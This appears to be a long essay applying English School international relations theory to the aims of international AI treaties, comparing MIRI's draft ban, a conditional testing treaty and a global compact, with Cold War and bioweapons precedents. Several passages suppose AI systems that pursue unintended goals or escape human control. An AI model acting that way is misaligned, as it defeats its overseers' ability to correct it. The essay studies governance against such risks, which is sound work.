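In *From International to World Society?* (2004), Barry Buzan tried to resolve this deadlock by treating pluralism and solidarism as positions on one scale, which measures how much states share. At the pluralist end, states share little more than rules for coexistence. Toward the solidarist end, they work together on common projects or become more alike. They can move in that direction without agreeing on human rights, for instance by building a common market. Buzan also argued that some states follow rules because they are coerced, some because they calculate that it is in their interest, and some because they believe the rules are right. He expected rules to last longer when states believe in them.

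In *Structure, norms and normative theory in a re-defined English School*, Williams accepts much of this and agrees with Buzan that the values states hold in different fields very rarely match. Two governments may run a market together and still refuse to discuss each other's elections. Williams thinks this renews the case for pluralism, because it makes living with moral difference a permanent task at every level of politics. In his earlier article, he criticised the classical pluralists for ignoring globalisation and noted that the index of Jackson's book has no entry for it, or even for economics.

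### More than the prevention of catastrophe

The order that pluralists call minimal is less ambitious than solidarism, but it is still an expansive aim compared with preventing a catastrophe.

If the United States had used its nuclear monopoly in 1948 to force every other government to submit, without mass death, and had then kept the world's only nuclear arsenal, nuclear war between states would have become impossible. In a pluralist's view, international order would also have ended, because the society of states and the independence of its members would no longer have existed.

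An agreement could also secure considerable order in Bull's sense without making catastrophe unlikely. During the Cold War the superpowers exchanged ambassadors, signed treaties and respected each other's territory while each threatened to destroy the other's cities. An expansive aim includes both order and making catastrophe unlikely, so Bull's theory of international order covers only half of it.

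Bull's concept of world order covers the other half. He used the term for order that sustains the basic goals of social life for humanity as a whole. He considered it more fundamental than order among states, because states are only one way of grouping people and could one day be replaced by another. Order among states therefore has value only so far as it serves human beings. On these premises, a government that had to choose between human survival and the independence of states should choose survival. Bull nonetheless wrote what he called "an implicit defence of the states system", because he saw no alternative that was both likely and better. *Bull's Political Vision* (2017) stresses that this was a provisional judgement about his own time, which later readers need not share.

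### Order against justice

Bull distinguished three kinds of justice in world politics. Justice between states mostly means equal treatment, such as an equal right to independence. Human justice concerns what individuals are owed. Cosmopolitan justice concerns the good of humanity as a whole, as if all people belonged to one community. The institutions of order are only partly compatible with the first kind, since great powers have special privileges. They are less compatible with the other two, because a state that took foreigners' rights seriously would often have to interfere in how their governments treat them.

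This conflict arose over Goa, a territory on India's coast that Portugal had ruled since the sixteenth century. After India became independent in 1947, Portugal refused to discuss giving Goa up, and in December 1961 India took it by force. Western members of the Security Council objected that India had broken the United Nations Charter's ban on the use of force. India and its supporters replied that colonial rule was itself an injustice, so Portugal had no rightful possession to defend. The Soviet Union vetoed a resolution calling on India to withdraw. Each side was partly right, because India had broken a rule of order to correct an injustice that the rule protected.

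In Bull's account, conservatives put order first when it conflicts with justice, and revolutionaries put justice first even if that causes disorder. Liberals tend to deny that the conflict is real, and argue that only a just order can last. Bull leaned towards the conservatives, because people need some order before they can achieve anything else they value. But he refused to make this a general rule, since an order can be too unjust to be worth keeping, and a change can be so widely supported that it does little damage. One has to compare how much order and how much justice are at stake in each case.

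The liberal argument is stronger than this suggests, and Bull gave it more weight later in his life. By the early 1980s he was writing that the Western powers could not expect the poorer majority of states to uphold an order in which they had no stake, which implies that order depends on some justice, if only as a means.

### The realist objection

Realists doubt that the society of states exists in any meaningful sense. E. H. Carr, a British historian, argued in 1939 that supposedly universal principles usually express the interests of the powerful. Kenneth Waltz, whose version of realism dominated American scholarship in the 1980s, held that the distribution of power among states is the main cause of their behavior. On this view, Poland disappeared because it was weak, and talk of a balance or a society made no difference.

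Bull agreed with much of this. Andrew Hurrell, in his foreword to the 2002 edition of Bull's book, observes that without a balance of power the softer parts of international order, such as law and shared values, would be "so many castles in the air". Bull also valued the realist habit of exposing the interests behind noble language. But he argued that realists cannot describe power politics without mentioning rules. War differs from a brawl or a massacre because the people fighting recognise one another as acting for states, and know what counts as a declaration, a truce or a surrender. Likewise, a large army does not make a state a great power unless other states accept its claim to a special role.

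He also pointed out that when a state offers even a pretext for breaking a rule, it concedes that it owes other states an explanation in terms they accept. Russia did this in 2023 when it suspended New START, citing Western support for Ukraine instead of declaring that treaties do not bind it.

This shows that rules shape how states act and justify themselves, but not that a rule will stop a powerful state with much to gain, which Bull never claimed. The evidence from Kuwait is ambiguous. When Iraq annexed it in 1990, the Security Council authorised force and a coalition restored Kuwait's independence. A follower of Bull would say that the members of a society defended one of their own, while a realist would point out that Kuwait has oil. The survival of dozens of small states with nothing that anyone needs is better evidence for Bull, though the reason may be that conquest has become less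 profitable.

### Cooperation without a society

Robert Keohane, an American political scientist, argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that self-interested states will cooperate if they expect to deal with one another for a long time, even without a society of states or a dominant power to keep order. Institutions help, he argued, by making it easier to strike bargains and to find out who is cheating.

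In a simple model, two states each gain 3 for every year in which both show restraint. If one cheats, it gains 5 that year, but the other then retaliates permanently and the cheat gains only 1 a year afterwards. Let *d* be the value today of a gain of 1 next year. Restraint is worth 3/(1 − *d*) in total and cheating is worth 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*), so restraint is at least as good whenever *d* is at least one half. This holds even if the states share no values and feel bound by nothing. An institution that detects cheating sooner shortens the time in which the cheat gains 5, which makes restraint worthwhile even for less patient governments.

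Bull accepted self-interest as a motive, and Hurrell finds much of the same reasoning in Bull's account of why states respect sovereignty and keep agreements. The disagreement is about what states must already share before they can bargain. In the model, both states already know who the players are, what counts as cheating and what it means to have promised, all of which real states had to work out over centuries. Hurrell adds that Keohane's school mostly studied rich liberal states. These states already agreed on what a contract or a law was, so the school could overlook how much their cooperation depended on that agreement.

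Arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union is a fair test of the two theories, since the countries shared few political values. They still limited their arsenals, which supports Keohane's view that shared interests are enough. But they negotiated through ambassadors, put their agreements in written treaties, and accepted that treaties bind. A follower of Bull can say that this thin society was all they needed. The two theories are therefore less opposed than they look, since Keohane better explains why states keep a particular bargain and Bull better explains how they became able to make one.

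### The colonial objection

In *Beyond the Anarchical Society* (2002), Edward Keene challenged the history on which Bull relied. He argued that Europeans built two orders at once. Among themselves they practised toleration, so each ruler left the others' subjects alone. Elsewhere they sought to spread what they called civilisation, and they treated sovereignty as something they could divide and take over in pieces. British officials in India, for example, left many princes on their thrones but controlled their foreign relations and often much else.

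Keene found support for this second order in Grotius, whom Bull had used as a guide to relations between states in Europe. Grotius defended the Dutch East India Company's right to wage war and thought rulers could share or sell parts of their sovereignty. According to Keene, Bull had also inherited his picture of the states system from conservative historians of the Napoleonic period, who wanted to discredit the French Empire and so exaggerated how far European states had treated each other as equal and independent.

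The objection is especially damaging to pluralism. Pluralists present non-intervention as a rule that lets people with different values live side by side, but for most of its history the people who differed most from Europeans did not benefit from it. The objection is also a problem for solidarists, because colonial governments also claimed to intervene for the good of the people they ruled.

Bull was aware of the exclusion. Hurrell notes his lasting interest in those whom Europeans had placed outside their society as infidels, pirates or barbarians. In 1984 Bull and Adam Watson, a former diplomat, edited *The Expansion of International Society*, on how the rest of the world entered that society. Bull's essay "The Revolt against the West" described the struggles of colonised peoples for equal sovereignty, racial equality and economic justice. Coral Bell writes in her foreword to Bell and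 Thatcher's collection that Bull had planned more research on this revolt before he died.

A stronger reply is that colonised peoples demanded the rule of non-intervention that Europeans had denied them. Most new governments wanted sovereignty and a seat at the United Nations, and they became some of the firmest defenders of non-intervention. This suggests that the rule has value apart from the hierarchy in which it developed. It does not make Bull's historical account correct, and the new states joined on terms that others had largely set. Most of them kept borders that colonial officials had drawn, and they entered a United Nations in which five older powers held a permanent veto.

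## The case for preventing catastrophe and nothing more

Supporters of a minimal aim for AI agreements start from dangers that threaten all countries, whatever their other disagreements. The new states of the twentieth century disagreed with the old powers about justice, borders and much else, but a nuclear war between the superpowers would have threatened all of them. Thomas Greminger, who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), makes the case for a minimal aim in GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026). He writes that great powers want to exploit AI for their own advantage, but no responsible country wants to unleash a catastrophe. This shared instinct for self-preservation may make cooperation possible even where governments cannot agree on formal regulation. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, similarly proposes that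 Britain use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to secure global guardrails against loss of control of AI, but adds that this would need the support of the United States and China.

Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Every state has an interest in survival, whatever else it wants.
2. States agree most easily where their interests overlap.
3. Each further aim gives some state a reason to refuse.
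4. There is little time left to negotiate.

An agreement on advanced AI should therefore aim only to prevent catastrophe. People who accept this argument, called minimalists here, may care a great deal about jobs, human rights or the balance of power, but they want to pursue those goals elsewhere so that disputes over them cannot prevent the one agreement on which everyone's life may depend.

The argument also depends on the easily overlooked premise that such a narrow agreement would work. If every government signs it but one secretly breaks it, it may fail to prevent a catastrophe.

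### Agreeing on a rule without agreeing on why

In the 1990s the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined the term "incompletely theorised agreement" for a common practice in courts and committees, in which people accept the same rule or decision but leave the deeper reasons for it unsettled. Three legislators may vote to protect a wetland because one owns the hotel next door, another fears floods and the third loves birds, without first settling what nature is worth.

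The philosopher John Rawls had a related idea, the overlapping consensus, in which people with different religions and moralities accept the same principles of justice, each for their own reasons. Sunstein's version requires less agreement, because the parties need not share any principles beyond the rule itself. The 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights is a well-known case. Jacques Maritain, a French philosopher who took part in the preparatory discussions, reported that people with opposed ideologies could agree on a list of rights as long as nobody asked them why.

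Such agreements make most sense when nobody will settle the underlying dispute soon and the practical problem cannot wait. Writers on AI policy have borrowed the idea to encourage cooperation between researchers who worry about present harms, such as biased algorithms, and those who worry about far more powerful future systems. The idea applies to governments too. MIRI's draft treaty mainly addresses misalignment, the danger that an AI system will pursue goals its makers did not intend. But *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* points out that a halt would also reduce the risks of war, mass unemployment and misuse, so governments could support it without worrying about misalignment.

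The comparison with domestic law fails when the rule does not cover a case. Within a country, a court decides the case, and its ruling binds people whatever their reasons for accepting the rule. No court can do this for the United States and China. If an engineer finds a way to make models far more capable without any training, governments that signed for different reasons may disagree about whether to ban it, as they may about when to lift the limits.

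Minimalists can reply that precise rules leave fewer cases open to dispute. The MIRI draft sets numerical limits, as the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 did when it capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Countries don't need a shared philosophy to apply a numerical limit, although someone still has to choose the number.

### A ban run by Washington and Beijing

In the MIRI draft, by Aaron Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would lead a coalition that aims to include every other state. They would form its Executive Council, each with a veto, and the Council could later add members. A technical body under the Council would track chips, check how their owners use them and propose changes to the rules. Few governments recognise Taiwan as a state, so the draft suggests that it could accept the rules without signing, much as it already accepts nuclear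 inspections. States that refused to join would lose access to AI chips and to the machines that make them.

Developers could train models with less than 10^22 FLOP of compute without permission. For training runs between 10^22 FLOP and the ban at 10^24, a developer would have to submit its training code and give the technical body supervised access to its data. Training could start only after an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, had approved the run in writing, and it could use only techniques on an approved list. A stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of models that existed before the agreement. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. A treaty could not recall those models, but it could forbid large improvements to them.

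Each party would have 120 days to find every chip cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and move it into a declared facility. The party would also give the coalition a register of those chips, including any serial numbers it had, and update the register every 90 days. Inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips until engineers developed tamper-resistant devices that could do some of the checking.

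The most unusual part of the draft restricts research. Better algorithms have been cutting the compute needed to reach a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 FLOP today would need only 10^22 in a little over four years, and developers could then train it without telling anyone. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute by a factor of seven on its own. The draft would therefore restrict work on more efficient ways to train general-purpose systems, on training spread across many sites, and on better AI chips. Governments would check for forbidden research by interviewing scientists, protecting whistleblowers and using their intelligence services.

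People could keep using the AI systems they already had. MIRI lists medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation among the narrow applications that would remain legal. The technical body could authorise training above the ban's threshold for purposes it considered safe, such as self-driving vehicles, unless the United States or China objected.

### A pause that testers could order

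The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues recommend in their review, would let developers continue until testers found a reason to stop them. It relies on AI safety institutes, government bodies that examine advanced models, such as those in Britain and the United States. The institutes would set and revise a compute threshold, and developers of models above it would have to accept testing during development and audits of their security and management.

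The institutes would have to be convinced that a model did not pose an unacceptable risk from loss of control, another malfunction or malicious use. If they decided that it did, the government concerned would have to ensure that its development paused. The rule would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and it would make no exception for an international laboratory. Scholefield and colleagues leave out harms to employment, the environment and global equality because the proposals they review do not directly apply to those harms.

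The treaty has no threshold of its own, and the proposals in the review differ so widely that choosing one would be hard. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who proposed the global compute cap mentioned earlier, suggest 10^21 FLOP, while the campaign group PauseAI suggests 10^25, ten thousand times higher. Some proposals would also allow the most dangerous work to continue inside a single international laboratory.

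A government that doubts the danger can more easily sign a conditional treaty than a ban, because if its doubts are right, testers will find little and its companies will therefore lose little. MIRI objects that testers may find the danger too late, because nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce a dangerous system. It wants a limit on training low enough that no run comes close to producing one.

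### Four risks and a higher threshold

The Strategic Foresight Group, a research institute in Mumbai, makes the lightest of the three proposals. Strategic Foresight Group's *The Essential Convergence* (2026) calls for a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks that would leave each country's other AI rules alone. ICT4Peace, a foundation that co-hosted the report's launch in Geneva in July 2026, lists the four risks it covers:

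- AI-powered cyberattacks, with particular concern about AI in the systems that warn of nuclear attack and control nuclear weapons
- help with making biological or chemical weapons
- manipulation of public opinion on a very large scale
- irreversible loss of human control over highly autonomous systems

In GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), the compact would apply to models that took at least 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP to train and showed abilities well beyond the previous state of the art. These models would face closer scrutiny but not a ban. Developers would test them for the four dangers before release and report serious incidents within about 72 hours.

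The compact also gives countries without leading AI companies a role. They could refuse to buy or admit systems that did not meet their safety requirements, and developers who wanted access to a large market such as Brazil would have to comply. This would do little about a dangerous model that never left its developer's data centre.

The compact starts to apply at the bottom of the band, which is a hundred times higher than the level at which the MIRI draft would ban training. Both proposals aim to prevent catastrophe, so states that agreed on a minimal aim would still have most of the bargaining left to do.

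The Strategic Foresight Group chose its band because governments are already moving towards it. South Korea's AI law uses roughly 10^26 FLOP as a reference point, Chinese technical standards have a special tier near the same level, and a draft bill in the US Congress would set a comparable threshold. This is good evidence that officials in several countries have similar worries, but weaker evidence that their governments would accept a common limit. A government can identify a danger, and even test for it at home, without giving a rival any say over its programme. Some of the documents in the GCSP article come from companies and laboratories, such as G42 in the United Arab Emirates and the Shanghai AI Lab. The American executive order of June 2026 sets up a voluntary scheme and rejects mandatory licensing.

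### Does every state put survival first?

Governments have often risked destruction in pursuit of other goals. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy blockaded Cuba to force the Soviet Union to remove its missiles, and his aide Theodore Sorensen later reported that Kennedy had put the odds of war between one in three and even. AI can tempt leaders to take similar risks. Greminger quotes President Trump's remark in July 2026 that "whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period". A leader who believes this may consider some risk of catastrophe worth taking.

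The word "survival" can also refer to humanity, a government or its rulers. Human extinction would end every government, but a government can fall without anyone dying. Rulers who expect prison or death if they lose power may care more about keeping it than about a small risk to humanity.

A state can refuse to stop developing advanced AI because it cares only about survival. A government might see a 10 per cent chance that an AI race will kill everyone and a 20 per cent chance that its rival will win the race and conquer it, for a total chance of ruin of 30 per cent. If it stopped alone, the rival could still build an AI that kills everyone. That risk might stay at 10 per cent while the chance of conquest rose to 50, for a total of 60. If both stopped, and each could be sure that the other had, the total might fall to 5 per cent. This government would refuse to stop alone but would welcome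 an agreement it could trust.

Minimalists therefore need not claim that survival always comes first, only show that each government would be safer inside the agreement than outside it. But this argument depends heavily on verification, and it won't persuade a government that thinks catastrophe very unlikely and expects to win the race. MIRI's draft concedes that in mid-2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough about superintelligence to halt development. Scher and colleagues expect leaders to act once they understand the danger. Leaders may do so, but the evidence needed to convince them could come too late.

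### Who decides that a system is too dangerous?

An agreement to prevent catastrophe needs someone to judge which systems might cause one, and the science for doing so is poor. The latest International AI Safety Report describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world (Computer Weekly, *Second ever international AI safety report published*, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe.

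Test results are also hard to turn into decisions. Luca Righetti, a researcher cited by Scholefield and colleagues, argues that a model that fails a test of dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. It may answer hard questions about viruses and still be unable to help a novice make one. Righetti wants tests that would convince a sceptical policymaker, such as a controlled trial of whether AI helps non-experts to make biological weapons. Miotti and Wasil would require developers to show that their systems are safe, as regulators do in other dangerous industries, though they admit that nobody can yet fully show this for AI.

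Another difficulty with a conditional treaty is who does the testing. The most revealing tests require access to a model's inner workings, which a government may grant only to its own institute. American testers would then decide whether an American model had to be halted, and China would have to trust their judgment. If they cleared a model that gave the United States a military advantage, China would have good reason to doubt their independence.

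The MIRI draft is meant to avoid such judgements. It defines a superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test whether a system meets that definition, so the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds its training limits without permission is trying to build one. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve smaller training runs, so neither government has to trust the other's opinion.

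But giving each country a veto can also block decisions that have nothing to do with safety. A Chinese inspector could hold up a harmless American model because it competed with a Chinese one, and American inspectors could do the same in return. The veto could also obstruct safety measures. As algorithms improve, the limits will have to fall. The head of the technical body could lower them in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it, and a government whose companies were profiting from the old limit could refuse.

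The best minimalist reply is that rivals need a rule they can check more than they need a perfectly accurate one. A crude limit will forbid some safe models, but each side can check compliance by counting the other's chips. Each country should also hesitate to veto the other's models for petty reasons, since the other could retaliate against its own models awaiting approval. This is a reasonable defence of a fixed limit, and it counts against a treaty that depends on the judgement of national testers.

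### Values inside a narrow aim

Even a definition of catastrophe involves choices about what matters. In late 2025, two research groups at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the study defined a catastrophe as an event causing more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Hurricane Katrina would meet the financial threshold. The Chinese government would be unlikely to accept the democracy criterion if it meant democracy as Americans understand it.

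The experts also disagreed about which risks mattered most. When the researchers asked for their top three concerns, weapons and cyberattacks came first with only 26.8 per cent, just ahead of the centralisation of power at 23.5 per cent. The GCSP article presents the Strategic Foresight Group's list as four undisputed risks, but then calls loss of control the most debated of them. Manipulation of public opinion may prove even harder to agree on. If an American charity used AI to translate reports of a protest and send them to millions of people in China, the Chinese government might call it an attack even though the US government considered it journalism.

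Any limit also requires states to give something up, and they will value their losses differently. MIRI acknowledges that its agreement would mean giving up some benefits of more capable AI. A country with few doctors might lose more from a delay in medical AI than one with many. The GCSP article notes that India and many other countries in the Global South judge AI rules largely by who gets access to the best models.

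A warning about catastrophe will not always seem neutral. After Anthropic issued one in September 2026, Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, urged readers to take it seriously but not to treat it as cover for entrenching American laboratories or escalating rivalry with Beijing. A safety rule that only large companies could afford to follow might entrench those laboratories. A government that suspected this motive could reject the agreement even if it also feared catastrophe.

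Minimalists should concede, as Bayer does, that their aim rests on values. They can still argue that it rests on fewer values than the alternatives do, and that almost every government already accepts those values. To keep this advantage, they need a short list of catastrophes to prevent. Mass death and irreversible loss of control can stay on the list, but manipulation should probably come off. Permanent domination by one state is harder to place, for the reasons given earlier.

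### Do more aims mean fewer signatures?

If two governments each have an 80 per cent chance of accepting any given aim, and decide on each one separately, the chance that both accept a single aim is 64 per cent, and the chance that both accept three is 26 per cent (0.8^6). This is the simplest version of the case against adding aims. It leaves out the trades negotiators have long relied on, in which a government accepts an aim it dislikes in return for one it wants.

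Some evidence supports such bargains. Scholefield and colleagues cite a study by Steven Hoffman and others that found treaties worked better when they concerned trade or finance and included enforcement mechanisms. One AI proposal in their review applies this lesson by having states trade AI products only with countries that meet its safety standards. The MIRI draft also uses access to AI infrastructure to attract members.

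A minimalist can accept such provisions as a way to win signatures. But the finding about trade treaties may reflect their subject more than their design, because countries that sign them usually want to trade, whereas countries that limit AI give up something they want. Still, the premise that added aims drive states away is too strong. Some will, but others will bring states in, so negotiators have to ask which effect each aim would have.

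### Speed, and what happened with biological weapons

MIRI gives several reasons to act quickly. Some of the forecasters it cites expected AI to automate AI research between 2028 and 2033. Meanwhile, chips are spreading to more places, and governments may build secret data centres. MIRI estimated in 2025 that a Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone.

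The Biological Weapons Convention shows how quickly states can reach an agreement when its aim is narrow. In the late 1960s, talks on chemical and biological weapons were stuck because the Soviet Union insisted on dealing with both together. Britain proposed in 1968 to deal with biological weapons first. Many military officers considered biological weapons unreliable, and President Nixon renounced them for the United States in 1969. The Soviet Union accepted the separation in 1971, and the convention opened for signature in April 1972. States did not finish the chemical treaty until 1993.

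The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development and stockpiling of germs and toxins for hostile use. The aim stated in its preamble is to exclude their use as weapons "for the sake of all mankind". The convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet government signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. It created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian network that employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed tainted meat. Western governments suspected the truth but could not prove it until Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged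 the programme in 1992.

The Soviet Union built biological weapons even though it had the same interest as everyone else in avoiding a global plague. Ken Alibek, another senior scientist who left for the United States, later said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. If so, some of the people who made these weapons thought they were protecting their country. A common interest in survival was not enough to prevent the program without some way to know what the other side was doing.

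Minimalists can answer that the Biological Weapons Convention failed because it lacked inspectors, and that a broader aim would not have helped. In May 1972, a month after the convention opened for signature, Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two nuclear arms agreements and a statement of principles promising restraint and rejecting attempts to gain an advantage at the other's expense, but the Soviet germ programme still grew. A narrow agreement can also include strict inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers only one class of weapon, but its members have declared 97 production facilities and opened them to inspectors. During the 1990s, American and Russian officers carried out hundreds of inspections at each other's nuclear sites under the START I treaty.

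These examples show that rivals will admit inspectors for a narrow purpose, but they are weaker evidence that rivals would accept the inspections AI would need. Missile bases and poison-gas factories have few other uses, while a data centre may hold a bank's records, a company's designs and military files that inspectors might see. The United States objected to inspections of biological laboratories for the same reason. Inspectors also need to look where a government has not invited them. The chemical convention lets members demand short-notice inspections of suspicious sites, and the MIRI draft borrows this procedure, but no member requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

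Chips are easier to police than germs because they can't reproduce, whereas a scientist can grow a dangerous quantity of bacteria from a single vial. The MIRI draft's limits on chips therefore resemble nuclear inspection, which depends on tracking scarce materials. Its limits on research are much closer to the Biological Weapons Convention, because an algorithm, like a vial, is easy to hide. MIRI is reassured that perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden research, which makes it practical to interview them and encourage whistleblowers. But Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, employed a similar number of people and kept its main secret for about fifteen years.

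Minimalists reply that secret algorithms are of limited use without a large number of chips, so inspectors who control the chips can contain the damage. This is plausible for current methods, although MIRI warns that other approaches to AI might need far less compute. The margin for error is also smaller than it was for biological weapons. The Soviet programme violated the Biological Weapons Convention for years without causing a pandemic, so the convention had not yet failed at the minimal aim of preventing catastrophe. MIRI, by contrast, assumes that a single uncontrolled superintelligence would be fatal.

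Inspections also have to continue while the governments involved quarrel about other things. New START's inspections did not survive the quarrel over Ukraine, though minimalists can fairly say that no clause about stability would have kept Russian troops out of the country. Their agreement would still depend on China and the United States allowing inspectors into each other's data centres throughout a similar crisis over Taiwan.

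## The case for also securing stability among states

If a crisis over Taiwan could stop inspections, an agreement on AI depends on how well its signatories get along. People who favour an expansive aim start from this problem and can draw on a Cold War theory of arms control. Two books published in 1961 set it out: Bull's *The Control of the Arms Race*, and *Strategy and Arms Control* by the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin.

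Bull, Schelling and Halperin judged an arms agreement by how it changed the risk of war, whereas many supporters of disarmament judged it by how many weapons it removed. Schelling and Halperin defined arms control as military cooperation between potential enemies to make war less likely, limit its violence or reduce the cost of preparing for it. Rivals could therefore practise arms control by building more of some weapons, if the new ones were harder to destroy in a surprise attack.

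Suppose two countries each have 100 missiles with ten warheads apiece, and it takes two warheads to destroy a missile in its silo. Either country could destroy the other's whole force with 20 missiles and keep 80, so in a crisis each has a reason to fire first. A treaty that cuts both forces to 20 missiles leaves that reason in place, because either side could then destroy the other's force with four. A treaty that instead lets each side keep 100 missiles with one warhead apiece allows five times as many missiles but removes the reason to fire first, because an attacker would need 200 missiles to destroy its rival's force and would have only 100.

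A treaty on AI could ban every dangerous model and still leave its parties with reasons to fight. A government that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage may attack before that happens, or rush its own AI projects and skip safety checks. A ban on dangerous systems will not remove that government's fear if the rival can gain the advantage with permitted ones. An agreement to prevent catastrophe would then also have to reassure each party about the other's power.

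In this argument, stability is a means to the minimal aim. Schelling and Halperin treated a lower risk of war as a goal in itself, so by their standard an agreement would fail if its parties fought a war, even one well short of catastrophe.

### Does fear of a rival's lead cause war?

The Greek historian Thucydides blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on the growth of Athenian power and the fear it caused in Sparta. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) applies this idea to AI. It argues that governments will find AI harder to compare than planes or missiles, because AI is hard to count and tests of its abilities are often wrong. Two governments could each conclude that they would win a war. One might also enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already hacked its systems. A weaker state that was losing ground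 might let machines decide when to launch nuclear weapons, which has a precedent in the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains opposing views on whether haste is part of the danger. (Artificial general intelligence usually means a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks.) Miles Brundage argues that competition makes companies and countries cut corners on safety, and that companies are already doing so. Sarah Kreps thinks the greater danger is a long period in which nobody knows how far the others have got, so a faster and more open race might be safer. But rivals have good reasons to hide their progress, so making the race open would probably require some agreement.

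The historical evidence that fear of a rising rival leads to war is mixed. In 1914 some German leaders preferred to fight before Russia completed a large military expansion, which they expected by about 1917. But the United States did not attack the Soviet Union before its first nuclear test in 1949, or China before its first in 1964, although some Americans proposed it. Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The United States and China can both retaliate, so neither is likely to start a war over AI unless it is very afraid.

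How much of this fear a ban would remove depends on its terms. Under the conditional treaty described earlier, testers would clear a safe model even if it gave the United States a large military advantage, so China would have as much to fear as before. The MIRI draft would remove much more of the fear, since nobody could train a system powerful enough to overturn the military balance. Each government would still have to consider that if the ban collapsed, the state with the most chips could race ahead. The case for adding assurances about power is therefore strong for light agreements but much weaker for a complete halt.

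### A promise the stronger state will not keep

War destroys lives and property, so two governments that could foresee its outcome should both prefer to agree to that outcome without fighting. In a 1995 article, the political scientist James Fearon asked why governments sometimes fight anyway. One of his answers was the commitment problem, which arises when a state cannot credibly promise not to use power it will have later.

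Suppose two states dispute a stake worth 1, and one of them will soon have far better AI. If the weaker state fights now, it can expect 0.4 of the stake, minus 0.1 for the damage war does, which leaves 0.3. If it waits, its rival will be so strong that the weaker state can expect only 0.1, so it attacks. War leaves the stronger state with 0.6 minus 0.1, or 0.5, so it would do better to promise the weaker state 0.3 and keep 0.7. But the weaker state knows that once its rival has the better AI, the rival will have no reason to hand over more than 0.1, so the promise doesn't prevent the attack.

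The states in this example fight because power is about to shift quickly and nothing will make the stronger state keep its promise. Neither is unusually aggressive or misinformed. An agreement could slow the shift enough that waiting is worth at least 0.3 to the weaker state, or it could make the promise harder to break. An unreliable promise might be enough if it is generous. A promise of 0.5 that has an even chance of holding is worth 0.3 (half of 0.5 plus half of 0.1) to the weaker state, and the stronger state can still expect 0.7.

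Much depends on whether waiting would leave the weaker state with so little. In his chapter for the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon himself doubts that AGI will end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers. To disarm an enemy in one strike, a state would have to carry out an extremely complex attack that it could never fully rehearse, while the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and disconnect them from networks. If he is right, invading a nuclear-armed state that has fallen behind in AI would still be unsafe, and that state may do better by waiting than by going to war. Karl Mueller replies in the same volume that stability depends on what leaders believe, so a government that wrongly expects to lose its deterrent may still attack.

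*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the opposite assumption to Fearon's, that the first state to build an AGI that it controls will dominate its rival completely. Its mathematical model compares this race with a nuclear standoff, in which a first strike pays only if the prize is worth more than

V = (I + (1 − p)D) / p

Here *p* is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, *D* is the damage if it does not, and *I* is the loss from acting in either case. If *p* is 0.1, *D* is 100 and *I* is 1, the prize must be worth at least 910 for a strike to make sense. If *D* doubles, that minimum rises to 1,810. More destructive weapons therefore give each side a stronger reason to wait.

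In the model's AGI race, a state that waits does not make a catastrophe any less likely, because its rival may cause one instead. The risk of disaster therefore gives neither state a reason to hold back. This result depends on the rival racing whatever the first state does. If both states could verify each other's restraint, each would reduce the danger by waiting, and the risk of disaster would give both a reason to hold back.

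### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes relying on the threat of sabotage where a promise would not be credible. The proposal is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If a state aggressively tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They might first corrupt a training run in secret, then openly launch cyberattacks and strikes on data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. A government that expects this may not start the project, or may admit inspectors to prove that it hasn't.

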